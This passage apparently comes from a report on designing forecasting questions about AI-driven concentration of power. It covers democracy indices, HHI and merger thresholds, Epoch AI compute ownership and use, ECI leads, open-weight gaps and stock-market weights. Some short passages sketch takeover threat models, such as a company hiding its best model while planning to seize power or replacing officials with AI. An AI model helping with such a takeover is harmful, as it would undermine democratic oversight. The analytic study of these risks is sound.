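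The paper presents the index as an early pilot and lists many of its limits. The index leaves out AI inside the executive branch, which could remove the officials who now restrain a president. It treats AI only as a tool, ignores ways in which AI could help democracy, and does not penalize countries for missing data. The polarization indicators are less consistent with one another than those for the other drivers. The averaging method also greatly affects some countries' rankings. New Zealand ranks 10th with a plain average but 19th with a geometric one, which penalizes a single weak driver more heavily.

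### Questions that need no verdict on the cause

A question author can avoid asking an administrator to rule on causes by writing a pair of conditional questions, such as "If the national police use live facial recognition in every large city by 2030, will the country's LDI be at least 0.10 lower for 2035 than for 2026?" and the same question beginning "If they do not". Only one condition can come true, and the other question is annulled. The will_aldred question about democracy five years after AGI is like one half of such a pair. The other half would have to ask about democracy by a fixed date in a world without AGI.

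The difference between the two forecasts tells a reader how much AI adoption would change forecasters' expectations. It is not an estimate of AI's effect. Suppose forecasters think there is a 30% chance that the next government will be power-hungry. Such a government has an 80% chance of adopting the technology and a 50% chance of causing the decline. For an ordinary government the chances are 20% and 5%. AI itself has no effect at all in this example. The correct forecasts are still far apart:

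- if the police adopt the technology: (0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.05) / 0.38 = 33%
- if they do not: (0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.05) / 0.62 = 9%

Adoption is a bad sign here only because of what it reveals about the government. A condition that depends more on chance, such as a court ruling that could go either way, would reduce this problem, but few national decisions about AI are that random.

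Annulment also leaves the forecasts on the condition that fails unscored. An author can avoid this by asking three ordinary questions: whether the police will adopt the technology, whether the LDI will fall, and whether both will happen. If the forecasts are 40%, 20% and 14%, the implied chance of a decline is 14/40, or 35%, with adoption and 6/60, or 10%, without it. All three questions resolve, so forecasters receive a score for each. But different people may answer each question, and small inconsistencies between their forecasts can distort the implied chances.

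An author could also compare groups, for example by asking whether the average LDI of five named countries that use AI heavily will fall by at least 0.05 more than the average of 20 other named countries. The answer is a difference-in-differences estimate and has the same weaknesses, including the chance that one country determines the result. Using each group's median instead of its average can limit that risk.

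A question writer who only wants to know whether AI was involved can require both a fall in the LDI and a finding by a court, a parliamentary inquiry or a named news organization that the government used AI against its opponents. Meeting both conditions would not show that AI contributed to the fall. The second condition also depends on courts and journalists being free to investigate, so the question is most likely to wrongly resolve No in the countries where the government has gained the most control.

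## Market shares and compute ownership

Economic measures such as ownership of the world's AI chips are directly about AI, so resolving a question with them doesn't require working out whether AI caused the result, as it does with democracy scores. The question writer still has to decide which companies and products make up the market. Companies also rarely disclose how many chips they own or use, so the writer has to rely on estimates, such as those published by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute.

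### Concentration ratios and the HHI

A concentration ratio is the combined market share of the largest few companies in a market. If the five largest have 71% of the market, the five-firm ratio is 71%. The ratio doesn't show how the five divide that share. They could have 14.2% each, or one could have 67% and the others 1% each.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) adds the squares of all the companies' percentage shares:

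HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring the market shares gives large companies more weight. Five companies with 14.2% each contribute about 1,010 points, while one with 67% and four with 1% each contribute about 4,490. A company with the whole market has an HHI of 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the effective number of companies, so an HHI of 2,500 is equivalent to four companies of equal size.

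US competition authorities use the HHI to screen mergers. Under *Guideline 1* of the Department of Justice's 2023 Merger Guidelines, a market with an HHI above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The authorities presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the HHI by more than 100 and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged company more than 30% of the market. The companies can try to rebut this presumption. A merger between companies with market shares of *a*% and *b*% raises the HHI by 2*ab*, so a company with 20% buying one with 5% adds 200 points.

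The authorities have changed these thresholds twice. The threshold for a highly concentrated market was 1,800 from 1982 until 2010, when they raised it to 2,500. The 2023 guidelines lowered it back to 1,800 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). A market with an HHI of 2,200 is therefore highly concentrated today but was only "moderately concentrated" under the 2010 guidelines. The Trump administration kept the 2023 version. Conversable Economist's *The 2023 Merger Guidelines Will Remain* (2025) quotes a memorandum confirming this from Andrew Ferguson, then the new head of the Federal Trade Commission. The guidelines still shape how the authorities review mergers, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a legal guide updated in July. Resolution criteria should state the number rather than the label, in case the threshold changes again.

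The thresholds also apply only to mergers, so a company that reaches 60% of a market by growing does not trigger them. No value of the HHI marks the point at which a company becomes too powerful for a government to restrain.

### Revenue, users, tokens or chips

An AI company's market share depends on which market is measured. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore have about 91% of the eight companies' AI revenue, and the HHI is at least 4,100 however the two divide it. Including Google, Microsoft and Meta would lower both figures.

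Revenue shares also depend on the period measured. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized run rate (its current revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026. If a rival earned a steady $30 billion a year, each company would have half of their combined run rate at the end of March. But if Anthropic's rate rose evenly over the quarter, it would have earned only about 39% of their combined revenue for those three months. Criteria should also state who gets credit for sales through a cloud company. For example, when Microsoft sells access to an OpenAI model, the two companies share the money.

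Shares of users are harder to put into an HHI because one person can use several products. If 80 people out of 100 use one chatbot and 50 use another, adding the squares of those percentages gives 8,900. Rescaling the percentages first so they add up to 100% gives about 5,270. Counting users also treats someone who asks one question a week the same as a programmer who runs AI agents all day.

Token counts, which track the pieces of text that models read and write, are a closer measure of how much work a model does. But a wordy model uses more tokens for the same task, and outsiders have to rely on vendors' figures because they can't count the tokens a company processes on its own servers.

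Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), an investor's index, counts citations of different AI chips and projects 49,339 for 2026, with Nvidia's chips still the default choice. The index measures what researchers write about, so it would not count a company that trained the world's best model but published nothing.

### How Epoch works out who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates how many chips each manufacturer has sold, mainly from the manufacturer's revenue and reports of average prices. It then converts these counts to H100-equivalents by comparing each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic with that of Nvidia's H100. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

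The next step is to assign the chips to owners. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-center revenue, but not how much each one buys. According to its methodology, Epoch AI divides that half using analysts' estimates, then adjusts the result to fit the companies' capital spending. For example, it raised Meta's share of Nvidia's data-center revenue for 2025 from about 11% to 13% because Meta's total spending had grown quickly.

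Large customers also pay less per chip, so they get more chips than their share of revenue suggests. If they make up a fraction *h* of the market and get a discount of *d*, Epoch multiplies their chip counts by:

(1 − *hd*) / (1 − *d*)

With half the market and a 10% discount, the factor is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06.

Epoch uses different methods for other owners. It estimates the holdings of xAI, now part of SpaceX, from the capacity of its data centers, and those of the cloud company CoreWeave from its disclosures about chips and electric power. It counts all the chips that Google and Amazon design as their own. It puts the rest in a category called "Other", which contains roughly a quarter of Nvidia's computing power.

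Epoch AI attributes ownership informally, without strict legal or financial criteria, according to its *FAQ*. For example, it attributes all of SpaceX's Colossus 2 data center to xAI, although outside investors own part of it. If a company sold half of its data centers to investors but kept running them, Epoch's figures might not change.

### 71% or two-thirds?

Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. In a spring 2026 newsletter post, however, it put their share at about two-thirds, up from about 60%.

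A correction probably explains the difference. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) reports that in April the institute found it had counted some of Oracle's chips a second time under "Other", which inflated the world total by around a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. Epoch does not say that this is why the two figures differ, but the arithmetic is consistent with it. If the five owned 14.2 million of 20 million H100-equivalents, their share was 71%, and an extra million in the total would have lowered it to 68%. The same error would have turned 63% into 60%.

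A question on whether the five companies owned at least 70% at the end of 2025 would have resolved No before the correction and Yes after it, even though ownership had not changed. As with V-Dem's scores, the criteria need to specify a release and a cut-off date for corrections.

Epoch's data also cast doubt on a figure that Stead and Hobbs cite, which gives Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone over two-thirds of global compute. Epoch estimates that Meta owned roughly 10%, which leaves not much more than 60% for the other three, even before subtracting Oracle's share. The two-thirds figure is probably the combined share of all five companies.

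Changing the unit could also change the shares. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index of how well chips run trained models, accounting for memory and the links between chips. Its *AI chips* page reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by this index, while compute measured by 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold. Companies with the newest chips would probably have larger shares on the new index than in H100-equivalents.

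### China's share

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Each of the four largest American hyperscalers owned more, and Google owned about 25%. The Chinese figure excludes chips smuggled into China despite US export controls.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the amount of smuggled compute in two ways. One adds up the cases in indictments and news investigations, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The other multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the amount each sells. The combined estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

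Nvidia had already sold the smuggled chips, so the world total included them under another owner. Epoch assumes that they did not come from the largest customers' purchases, so moving them to China raises its share to about 8% or 9% and leaves the hyperscalers' share unchanged. Across the interval, China's share ranges from about 7% to 13%. Epoch's chart shows smuggled chips only if the reader switches them on, so the answer to a question about whether China owns at least 7% could depend on that setting.

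Another Epoch measure, based on customs records and China's own production, puts about 10% of AI compute since 2022 in China and 72% in the United States. It counts chips by location rather than owner, so chips that an American company puts in Malaysia count toward Malaysia. China's share in both this measure and the ownership figure excludes the foreign chips that Chinese companies rent over the internet.

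### From owners to users

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. They rent from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, and Epoch's ownership data list those chips under the cloud companies. Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, but its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, shares them with cloud customers and Google's other products.

For this reason Epoch also estimates how much compute developers use, drawing on different evidence for each company. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch converts into chips using assumptions about the mix of chip models. For DeepMind and Meta's laboratory, Epoch has to estimate how the parent company divides its chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these figures for December 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents.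 The last two columns show how these figures produce an HHI among the five developers.

| Developer | Estimate | 90% interval | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 25.8% | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 16.3% | 264 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 10.0% | 101 |
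| Total | 6.13 | | 100% | 2,219 |

An HHI of about 2,200 is above the 1,800 threshold, as it would be for any five companies. Five equal shares give an HHI of 2,000, and unequal shares or fewer companies give a higher figure. A question asking whether the HHI among five named developers will exceed 1,800 therefore can't resolve No, even if some of them drop out.

Adding companies to the data has a large effect on the HHI. If Epoch began to cover a sixth developer with 0.6 million H100-equivalents, the HHI would fall to about 1,920 even if the original five kept all their chips. Epoch could easily add developers. Epoch AI (2026) says it began with American developers partly because it knows that industry best, and that the data should in principle include leading Chinese laboratories.

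The five also use less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest runs smaller developers' models, social media recommendation systems, scientific research and much else. If the market is defined as all AI compute, the five developers contribute far less to the HHI, and how much less depends on the total. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but chips take time to install. Epoch puts the amount in operation at about 16 million if installation takes one quarter and 12 million if it takes two. *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, January 2026) gives a total of 15 million, which the table also includes, although later estimates have superseded it.

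| World total (millions) | Share used by the five | Their contribution to the HHI |
|---|---|---|
| The five only (6.13) | 100% | 2,219 |
| 12 | 51% | 578 |
| 15 | 41% | 370 |
| 16 | 38% | 325 |
| 20 | 31% | 208 |

Other users would add little to these figures if they are small. With a total of 15 million, they would add at most about 240 points if none used more than SpaceXAI.

The choice of total could decide a merger case. If OpenAI and Anthropic merged, the HHI among the five would rise by about 1,100, and the authorities would presume the merger was illegal. With 15 million as the total, the HHI would rise by about 180, and the merged company would hold about 20% of the market. Neither presumption would then apply, as long as the rest of the market was as fragmented as in the example.

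When the market is defined as all AI compute, ownership is more concentrated than use. Google's 25% share contributes 625 points to the HHI for owners. The other four hyperscalers together hold 46%, which contributes at least another 529, so the total is at least 1,150.

### Can anyone tell who is ahead?

OpenAI has the highest estimate, but its interval overlaps almost completely with DeepMind's. If the errors are independent and roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the chance that OpenAI actually used more compute than DeepMind is only about 60%. The question "Which developer used the most compute at the end of 2025?" therefore has a clear answer if the resolution criteria name Epoch's central estimate rather than the true amount.

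The order of two companies can be clear even when their intervals overlap. OpenAI's interval also overlaps with Anthropic's, yet Epoch considers Anthropic "almost certainly well behind". Estimates for two companies can share an error. If Epoch has overestimated Nvidia's total sales, it has probably overestimated the holdings of every large Nvidia customer, and correcting the mistake would lower all of those estimates together. Epoch also has evidence that compares OpenAI and Anthropic directly. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, against 1.9 for OpenAI. The memo is a rival's estimate, but Anthropic's reported spending on cloud computing in 2025 was also lower, at just over 40% of OpenAI's.

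The definition of "use" could matter more than errors in the estimates. In its May 2026 newsletter, Epoch left out the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, since OpenAI doesn't control them. Including them might raise OpenAI's total by 25%, or more than 400,000 H100-equivalents, while the gap between OpenAI and DeepMind is 160,000.

A question about a large lead is much less likely to resolve incorrectly. On the same assumptions as before, there is only about a 4% chance that either OpenAI or DeepMind used more than twice as much compute as the other. The question "Will one developer use at least twice as much compute as any other?" would therefore have resolved No for 2025, and that answer would almost certainly have been correct. A narrow lead is weak evidence of concentrated power anyway, and the developer with the most compute may not have the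 most capable model.

The HHI depends little on which developer leads. With DeepMind at the bottom of its interval and the others at their central estimates, it would still be about 2,220. With DeepMind at the top, it would be about 2,450, and DeepMind would be far ahead of OpenAI. This makes questions about the HHI easier to resolve, but it also makes the HHI a poor sign of entrenchment, because five developers could trade places every year while it stayed at 2,219. Detecting entrenchment requires a question that follows a named company, such as whether the leader in 2030 will have at least twice its nearest rival's compute in each of the next five years.

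Forecasters would also have to wait longer for the answer. Epoch published its estimates for December 2025 in September 2026, whereas the democracy indices for 2025 were all out by April.

### When rivals rent from each other

Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. SpaceX, which trains its own models, also rents capacity to Google. Google rents chips to its competitors Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

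These contracts change the user figures but not the ownership figures. If 300,000 H100-equivalents had moved from SpaceXAI to Anthropic at the end of 2025, the HHI among the five users would have risen from 2,219 to about 2,360, while SpaceX would still have owned the same chips. Ownership can also change without a change in use. Google has so far kept the chips it designs, but its manufacturing partner Broadcom plans to sell some to Anthropic. If Anthropic bought chips like those it now rents, it would gain a share of ownership without being able to do anything new with them.

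Which figure matters more depends on the danger. A company that wants to replace thousands of officials with AI systems needs access to chips but doesn't have to own them. But if it rents them, the owner can refuse to renew the contract, and a government can pressure the owner, so the company's power may last only as long as the contract. Neither dataset records how long the contracts run or who can cancel them.

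The use of AI compute could become much more concentrated even if its ownership doesn't change. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch supposes that they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share would then grow by a third each year, double in about two and a half years and pass 80% within five. Epoch does not present this as a forecast, and chip manufacturers may be unable to keep up. But if the two companies rented the extra compute, the hyperscalers would still own most of the chips.

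The first section's question about whether one company would own more than half of the world's AI compute resolved Yes in the hidden takeover only because the ruling company owned its chips. If the company had rented them all, the question would have resolved No. Question writers can instead ask whether any company will own or use more than half, and state whether the total counts chips sold or chips in operation.

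## Counting frontier developers and measuring the leader's margin

The developer with the most chips doesn't always have the best model, so forecasters also ask how many developers are at the frontier and how far ahead the leader is. The answers depend heavily on the cutoff chosen for the frontier. On a single set of test scores, the number of frontier developers at the end of 2025 could be anything from two to eight.

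### Counting by training compute

As of November 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *How many Frontier AI labs will there be on Dec 31, 2025?* (dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred, 2023) expected six labs. A related question, which Manifold copied from Metaculus, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind as the companies that qualified in April 2023. Meta, Yandex, Amazon and Hugging Face would have qualified with about ten times more training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model.

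A test of this kind can be easy to pass. *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in a non-Democracy before 2026?* (PeterWildeford, 2023) opened in May 2023 and resolved Yes on September 6, more than two years before its deadline. The date suggests that the trigger was Falcon-180B, a model that a research institute in the United Arab Emirates released that day. A similar question about China, *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), resolved Yes in May 2024.

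More models pass a fixed compute threshold every year, because the compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold annually. The European Union's AI Act sets extra requirements for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Kumar and Manning (2025) counted about 30 such models in April 2025 in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). They projected between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. For a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, they projected a rise from two models to between 45 and 148.

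If the largest model's training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a threshold that only the largest model passes today will be about a ninetieth of the largest model's compute in three years (4.5³ ≈ 91). A question on whether fewer than three developers will have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations would then resolve No even if one company used 50 times as much compute to train its models as anyone else.

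These projections also count models, not developers, so a company that releases four large models adds four to the total. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) treats models that share one original training run as a single model, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 count as one. They would count as two if a question counted every release.

A relative threshold stays useful for longer than an absolute one. Kumar and Manning expect the number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to stay at about 14 to 16 a year. The count depends on the factor chosen, however. *Long list of AI questions* defines a developer as "leading" if it has come within a factor of 100 of the largest training run in the past two years. At 4.5-fold annual growth, a factor of 100 is about three years of progress.

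Kumar and Manning's method also gives a rough measure of concentration. If the largest training run used half of all the training compute in a year, at most two developers could have trained a model of that size. If it used 5%, up to 20 could have. In their data for 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra used 37%, so at most one other developer could have trained a model that large.

Margins in compute also go out of date. Metaculus (2025) asked how many more operations the largest model from a non-authoritarian country would use than the largest from an authoritarian one at the start of 2030. The median forecast was 3.1×10²⁵. Epoch AI roughly estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used 16 times that amount in total. A ratio would have been better, because two very large models can differ by an enormous number of operations even when they are nearly equal in size.

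Developers also rarely say how much compute they used. To resolve a question about models above 10²⁷ operations, the RAND Forecasting Initiative uses developers' own statements first and Epoch's estimates second.

### Counting by benchmark score

Question writers can avoid estimating compute by using benchmarks, which are standardized tests for AI models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 of them into one score, according to Epoch AI. Models rarely take all the same tests, and the best ones outgrow the older tests. Epoch AI therefore borrows a method from education that compares students who sat different exams. It estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, typically with a curve like this:

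expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

The slope is how sharply a benchmark's scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 0.1, a model 10 points more capable should score 73%.

Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. The scale has no natural zero or maximum, so a model with 165 points is not 10% more capable than GPT-5.

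An author can count the developers whose best model scores within a set distance of the top score. The table applies this method to the scores that Epoch AI used in September 2026.

| Maximum distance from the top score | Developers at the end of 2025 | Developers at the end of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 2 | 2 |
| 6 points | 3 | 4 |
| 8 points | 3 | 8 |
| 10 points | 6 | 8 |
| 12 points | 8 | 9 |

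The example question in the first section was whether a tracker would list fewer than three frontier developers. For the end of 2025, that question would resolve Yes with a limit of five points and No with a limit of six. Anthropic's best model was 5.1 points behind OpenAI's, and the 90% interval for its score was almost five points wide, so the five-point count depends on a difference of 0.1 points, which is far too small to measure.

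The trend also depends on the limit. With a limit of eight points, the number of frontier developers rose from three to eight in eight months, but with a limit of five it didn't change. Falcon-180B would have failed all of these tests, because it scored 14 points below the GPT-4 of March 2023. If it did settle the question about non-democracies, it did so because its training run was large, not because it seriously challenged the leaders.

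### Named lists and reputations

The simplest way to define frontier developers is to list them. One Manifold question limits "frontier AI company" to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A fixed list leaves no dispute about who counts, so it suits a question about what those companies will do. It doesn't work for counting developers, because companies can drop off it but new ones can't be added. Microsoft was on the list of April 2023, but by the end of 2025 its best model on the ECI was 24 points behind the leader.

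Manifold's *Will xAI AI be a Major AI Lab by 2025?* relied on reputation instead. It asked whether people commonly saw xAI as in the same tier as OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, which its author admitted was subjective. Its takeover rule is useful, though. The question would resolve No if an existing top developer absorbed xAI, but a purchase by a company outside that group wouldn't count against xAI. A question that counts developers needs a similar rule, because a merger can remove a competitor while both companies' models stay on sale.

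### How long is a five-point lead?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. Two days later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that it had scored 174 on the ECI. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

To convert points into time, a forecaster can divide the lead by the speed at which the record usually rises. Epoch AI puts that speed at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering:

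lead in months = 12 × (174 − 169) / 14 = 4.3

At the 6 points a year typical of earlier models, the same five-point lead would equal ten months. Both figures are estimates of how long the record would normally take to rise by five points. They do not predict when a rival will catch up, since the rival may have a better model almost ready.

By November 17, Epoch was reporting that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, named the two as the top models on the index. A question about whether any company led by at least four points would have resolved Yes on November 12 and No a week later.

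The table compares this lead with earlier ones, counting a company's lead as continuous if it replaced its own best model.

| Company taking the lead | Initial lead in points | Lead in days at 14 points a year | Days until another company caught up |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September 2024 | 6.6 | 173 | 200 |
| Google, March 2025 | 2.0 | 51 | 16 |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 2.4 | 63 | 216 |
| Google, November 2025 | 2.8 | 72 | 23 |
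| OpenAI, December 2025 | 2.0 | 52 | 180 |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | 0.8 | 20 | At least 84 |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | 5 | 130 | At most 8 |

In this small sample, the size of a lead is a poor predictor of how long the lead lasts. OpenAI stayed ahead for six or seven months at a time because it kept releasing better models, not because it started far ahead. No company held first place for a full year.

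### Writing a duration rule

A question about entrenchment should therefore require a company to keep its lead for a set period, and its author has to decide how often to check. OpenAI was in first place at the end of each quarter from June 2025 to March 2026, so quarterly checks would have missed Google's 23 days in the lead. Checks on the first of each month would have detected Google's lead.

Revisions can also create or erase a lead. In the data that Epoch AI used in May 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex scored 155.9, which put Google in first place for two weeks the previous winter. By September, revisions had changed the scores to 154.6 and 156.2, which erased Google's lead.

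The method changed in November. Bogaart and colleagues report that the change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average. The new method also lets Epoch state the probability that one model is more capable than another, such as 72% for GPT-6 Astra over Claude Opus 5.5. An author could require a probability of at least 95% instead of a margin in points. However, Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the new scores depend on how perfect results are treated. The curve above never reaches 100%, so Epoch has to count a perfect result as slightly less, and how much less affects the estimate.

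A one-point difference in score can change how a question resolves. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* has answers in bands of five points, and Fable 5.2 is one point below the boundary at 175. If Epoch revises its method, the question resolves on the latest scores at the end of the year, but its resolver may adjust them or declare the result ambiguous.

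A stricter rule might read:

> The question resolves Yes if one company's best publicly available model scores at least 3 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than every other company's on the first day of each of 12 consecutive months between January 2027 and December 2030. The company may lead with different models in different months. All scores come from the first data file that Epoch publishes after January 15, 2031. If Epoch has rescaled the index, the required margin is 15% of the gap between the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

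The rule also has to specify the general index, because the leader varies by subject. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that when GPT-6 Astra first took the overall lead, it was ahead in mathematics but three points behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

### The gap to open-weight models

Open-weight models are trained models that anyone can download. If they are close behind the leader's models, people who distrust the leader have an alternative that no company can withdraw, although they still need chips to run it.

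Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this gap on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. He looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched the best open-weight model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

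When Moonshot released Kimi's weights on November 4, the gap was 64 days. Nobody released a better open-weight model in the next 29 days, so the gap grew to 93 days. A question asking whether the gap was under three months would have resolved Yes on November 4 and No a month later. The average gap over a period is less sensitive to release dates.

Epoch AI calculated such an average for January to May 2026 and found a gap of four months, or 8 points on the ECI. Its rule was lenient: an open-weight model counted as caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of simulated samples. When Epoch instead required the open model's central score to be higher, the gap grew to six months. Dividing 8 points by 14 points a year gives seven months, so criteria need to specify how to convert points into months as well as which index to use.

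The measured gap depends just as much on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Epoch suggests that developers of open-weight models may tune them more aggressively to the public tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity, where a lead might be especially useful to someone trying to seize power.

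### Hidden models, shared suppliers and faster research

All of these measures cover only models that outsiders can test. Epoch notes that leading developers sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons. They may also limit who can use a model they release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but only approved organizations can use Mythos, which lacks some of Fable's safeguards. A company planning to take power would have good reason to keep its best model to itself, which could make it appear to be falling behind on a public index.

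A count can also overstate how independent the developers are. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all rent chips from Google, so three of those four developers depend partly on the fourth. An investor with large stakes in two of them could discourage them from competing. Resolution criteria can count companies under common control as one developer, but a minority stake or a chip contract is harder to classify. The count is more informative alongside the figures on who owns compute.

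The objection about small leads is harder to answer, because if AI speeds up AI research, the leader's models could help it pull further ahead. Suppose the leader is five points ahead and its rate of progress doubles to 28 points a year, while its rival stays at 14. After a year the lead is 19 points. But if the rival's models are nearly as good at research, both companies speed up and the lead hardly grows. Fable 5.2 scored above the trend, but Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is only one data point, and it was still just within the range Epoch's trend allowed. A high score also doesn't mean that a model can replace people. Hong tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

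Despite these weaknesses, counts and gaps are the earliest public signal that a developer is pulling ahead of its rivals. Epoch reported Fable 5.2's score within two days of its release, far sooner than compute estimates or democracy scores usually appear. In the example where the leader doubles its speed, the rival would fall more than ten points behind after just over four months. Anyone following the index could see the gap widen, as long as both companies kept releasing their best models.

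## Stock-market value and capital's share of income

A company can have the best model without making much money from it, so forecasters also look at where the money goes. If AI gives a few companies lasting control over much of the economy, investors should expect large profits from them, and their share of the stock market's total value should grow. If AI also replaces workers, pay should fall as a share of national income, and the share going to owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and companies, should rise. Both figures have moved in the expected direction, but they began to do so long before ChatGPT, and neither shows who makes a company's decisions.

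### The ten largest companies

The most common measure of stock-market concentration is the combined weight of the ten largest companies in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies. *It's a Concentrated World* (Carlson, 2026) put this weight at almost 40% in September 2026, up from 17% in 2015. *Is the S&P 500 still diversified?* (Greenberg, 2026) had reported a record 43% in July. Share prices changed between the two dates, and the figures may also be based on different counting methods. Google's parent, Alphabet, has two classes of stock in the index, so the ten largest stocks are not always the ten largest companies. A question about whether the weight will be above 40% in 2026 therefore needs to specify a date, a source and how to count Alphabet's two classes of stock.

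A quarterly series from S&P Dow Jones Indices, which runs the index, starts in 1965 and puts the weight of the top ten at almost 40% by mid-2025, a level last seen in the mid-1960s. The weight was about 30% at the end of 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, and fell to about 25% in 2022. The rise during the AI boom is therefore about ten points if measured from the end of 2021, or about fifteen if measured from a year later.

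The 1960s also show that a large weight may not last. Of the ten largest companies in June 1965, three later went bankrupt, and all ten shrank to much smaller weights. S&P Dow Jones Indices had to track 35 companies descended from the original ten through mergers and break-ups, and it says this involved some discretion. A question about named companies over a decade or more needs its own rule for mergers and break-ups.

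A company's share of the stock market also depends on which total is used. According to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Benchmarking Blue Chips* (2026), the S&P 500 was worth $58.4 trillion at the end of 2025 and the whole US market $66.0 trillion. A company worth $5 trillion would be 8.6% of the S&P 500 but 7.6% of the whole market, so it would pass an 8% threshold only if the S&P 500 were the total. Both totals leave out shares that insiders hold and rarely trade, which lowers the weight of companies whose founders kept large stakes.

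Question writers could use the technology sector's share of the S&P 500 instead of the top ten companies' share. The Business Times' *US tech stocks’ market dominance presents new risks* (2026) puts the sector's share well above its level in the dot-com bubble. But the index's official technology sector excludes Alphabet, Meta and Amazon, which S&P classifies as communication or consumer businesses.

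### AI companies outside the index

Anthropic went public in November 2026. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) notes that Anthropic and SpaceX, which had listed in June, were together worth about $3.7 trillion, but neither was in the S&P 500 yet. SpaceX had, however, joined the Nasdaq-100. OpenAI, whose valuation The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put at $852 billion in March, is still private and does not plan to list until 2027.

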